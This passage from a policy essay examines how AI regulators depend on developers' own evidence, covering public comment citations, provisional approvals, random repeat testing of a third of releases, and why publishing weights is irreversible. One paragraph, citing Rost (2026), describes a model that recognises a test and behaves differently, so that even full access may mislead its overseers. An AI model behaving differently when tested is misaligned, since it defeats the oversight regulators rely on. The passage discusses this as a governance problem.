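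When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The 64% figure is based on only 117 citations by businesses. Preprints are also normal in AI research, and made up 42% of all the research articles that commenters cited. A developer's preprint may be sound, but an official who relies on it does so without the check of peer review.

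Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone aren't a means of capturing regulators through information. This helps the legitimacy of AI rules, since officials who want independent evidence can find plenty of it in the comments, and anyone can read it. But the study measures only what commenters cited, not whether officials believed them, and companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. Earlier research reviewed in the study suggests that well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence on final rules than others.

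Few citations can also be a sign of dependence. A university that claims a safety test is unreliable has to point to a paper, which officials can read. A developer can say that in its experience the test would delay releases by three months, without citing anything, because the evidence is inside the company. Officials can then only take its word or ignore it. Tran and colleagues themselves suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or on their own authority. Few people outside the developers have seen how frontier models behave in training, so such assertions may matter more than citations when officials write rules about that behavior.

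### Relying on developers for now

Defenders of the present arrangements can admit most of these faults. Developers have the models first, and they have the computing power to test them and most of the people who understand them. A government that refused to use developers' evidence would have to ban every new model or let every one through unexamined. Requiring developers to run tests and record the results at least gives officials something to question. And as with Syngenta's bee studies, a developer's bad news about its own product is usually believable.

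A rule that rests on the developer's own evidence is usually better than none, unless it makes other people less careful. If hospitals or banks took a summary filed under SB 53 as a sign that California had examined a model, they might skip their own checks, and the public could end up less safe than with no rule. Regulators can reduce this danger by stating plainly what they haven't checked.

The claim that reliance is unavoidable is weaker. Some of the reliance is due to budgets. The AI Office had 140 staff in 2026, of whom 40 worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, and the EU could afford many more. Khan complained that the American government had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed. Britain's institute shows that a government can hire people who can test these models. Even when a regulator really is short of staff, a company's analysis doesn't become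 the regulator's own, by the reasoning of *Greene County*.

It is less clear whether money would be enough. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six ways of governing AI and related technologies against requirements from political theory, one of which is that authorities give reasons people can reasonably accept. Rost argues that forced disclosure mostly solves the problem when a company hides a simple system behind trade secrets, but not when a model recognises a test and behaves differently, because then even full access may mislead the overseer. Across the six cases, legitimacy came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system.

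These are one person's ratings, and Rost acknowledges that six cases can't show which of two explanations is right. Oversight of frontier AI may be weak because its institutions are new and often voluntary, or because the models are advancing beyond their overseers' ability to assess them. Those who defend relying on developers "for now" assume the first explanation, under which the need to rely on them will gradually fade as institutions improve. If the second is right, public testers will face the same difficulty as private ones, and waiting will make it worse.

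Even on the hopeful assumption, necessity justifies only a provisional decision, which is less than its defenders need. If a regulator accepts a developer's word because nobody else can yet check it, that reason no longer applies once somebody can. The regulator should say publicly which findings rest on the developer's word alone, and set a date by which someone independent will have checked them. If that date passes without a check, the permission should lapse.

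The EU's repeated extensions of old pesticide approvals show why the last condition matters. The AI Act is even more vulnerable to delay than pesticide law, because developers hold no permission that could expire and can keep selling until the Commission establishes a breach.

A practical objection is that developers replace their models every few months, and an independent check might take that long, so every decision would remain provisional. One answer is to check the developer's honesty rather than every model. A public laboratory could pick a third of a developer's releases at random and repeat the main tests before those models went on sale. A developer that misreported its results every time would have a 13% chance of getting through five releases without a repeat test, since $(2/3)^5 \approx 0.13$. The other two-thirds of releases would go ahead on the developer's own evidence, which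 officials would have more reason to trust.

Such checks would still delay some good models. Stratfor warns that American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. That is a fair reason to keep the checks short and announce the rules in advance. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks when its models were withdrawn without explanation, and it might have lost less time under a published procedure.

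Provisional decisions also make sense only if somebody can reverse them. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June because customers used them through its own service. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, and no regulator can recall the copies. Permission to publish weights is therefore final, even if the law calls it provisional, so the independent check has to happen before permission is given.
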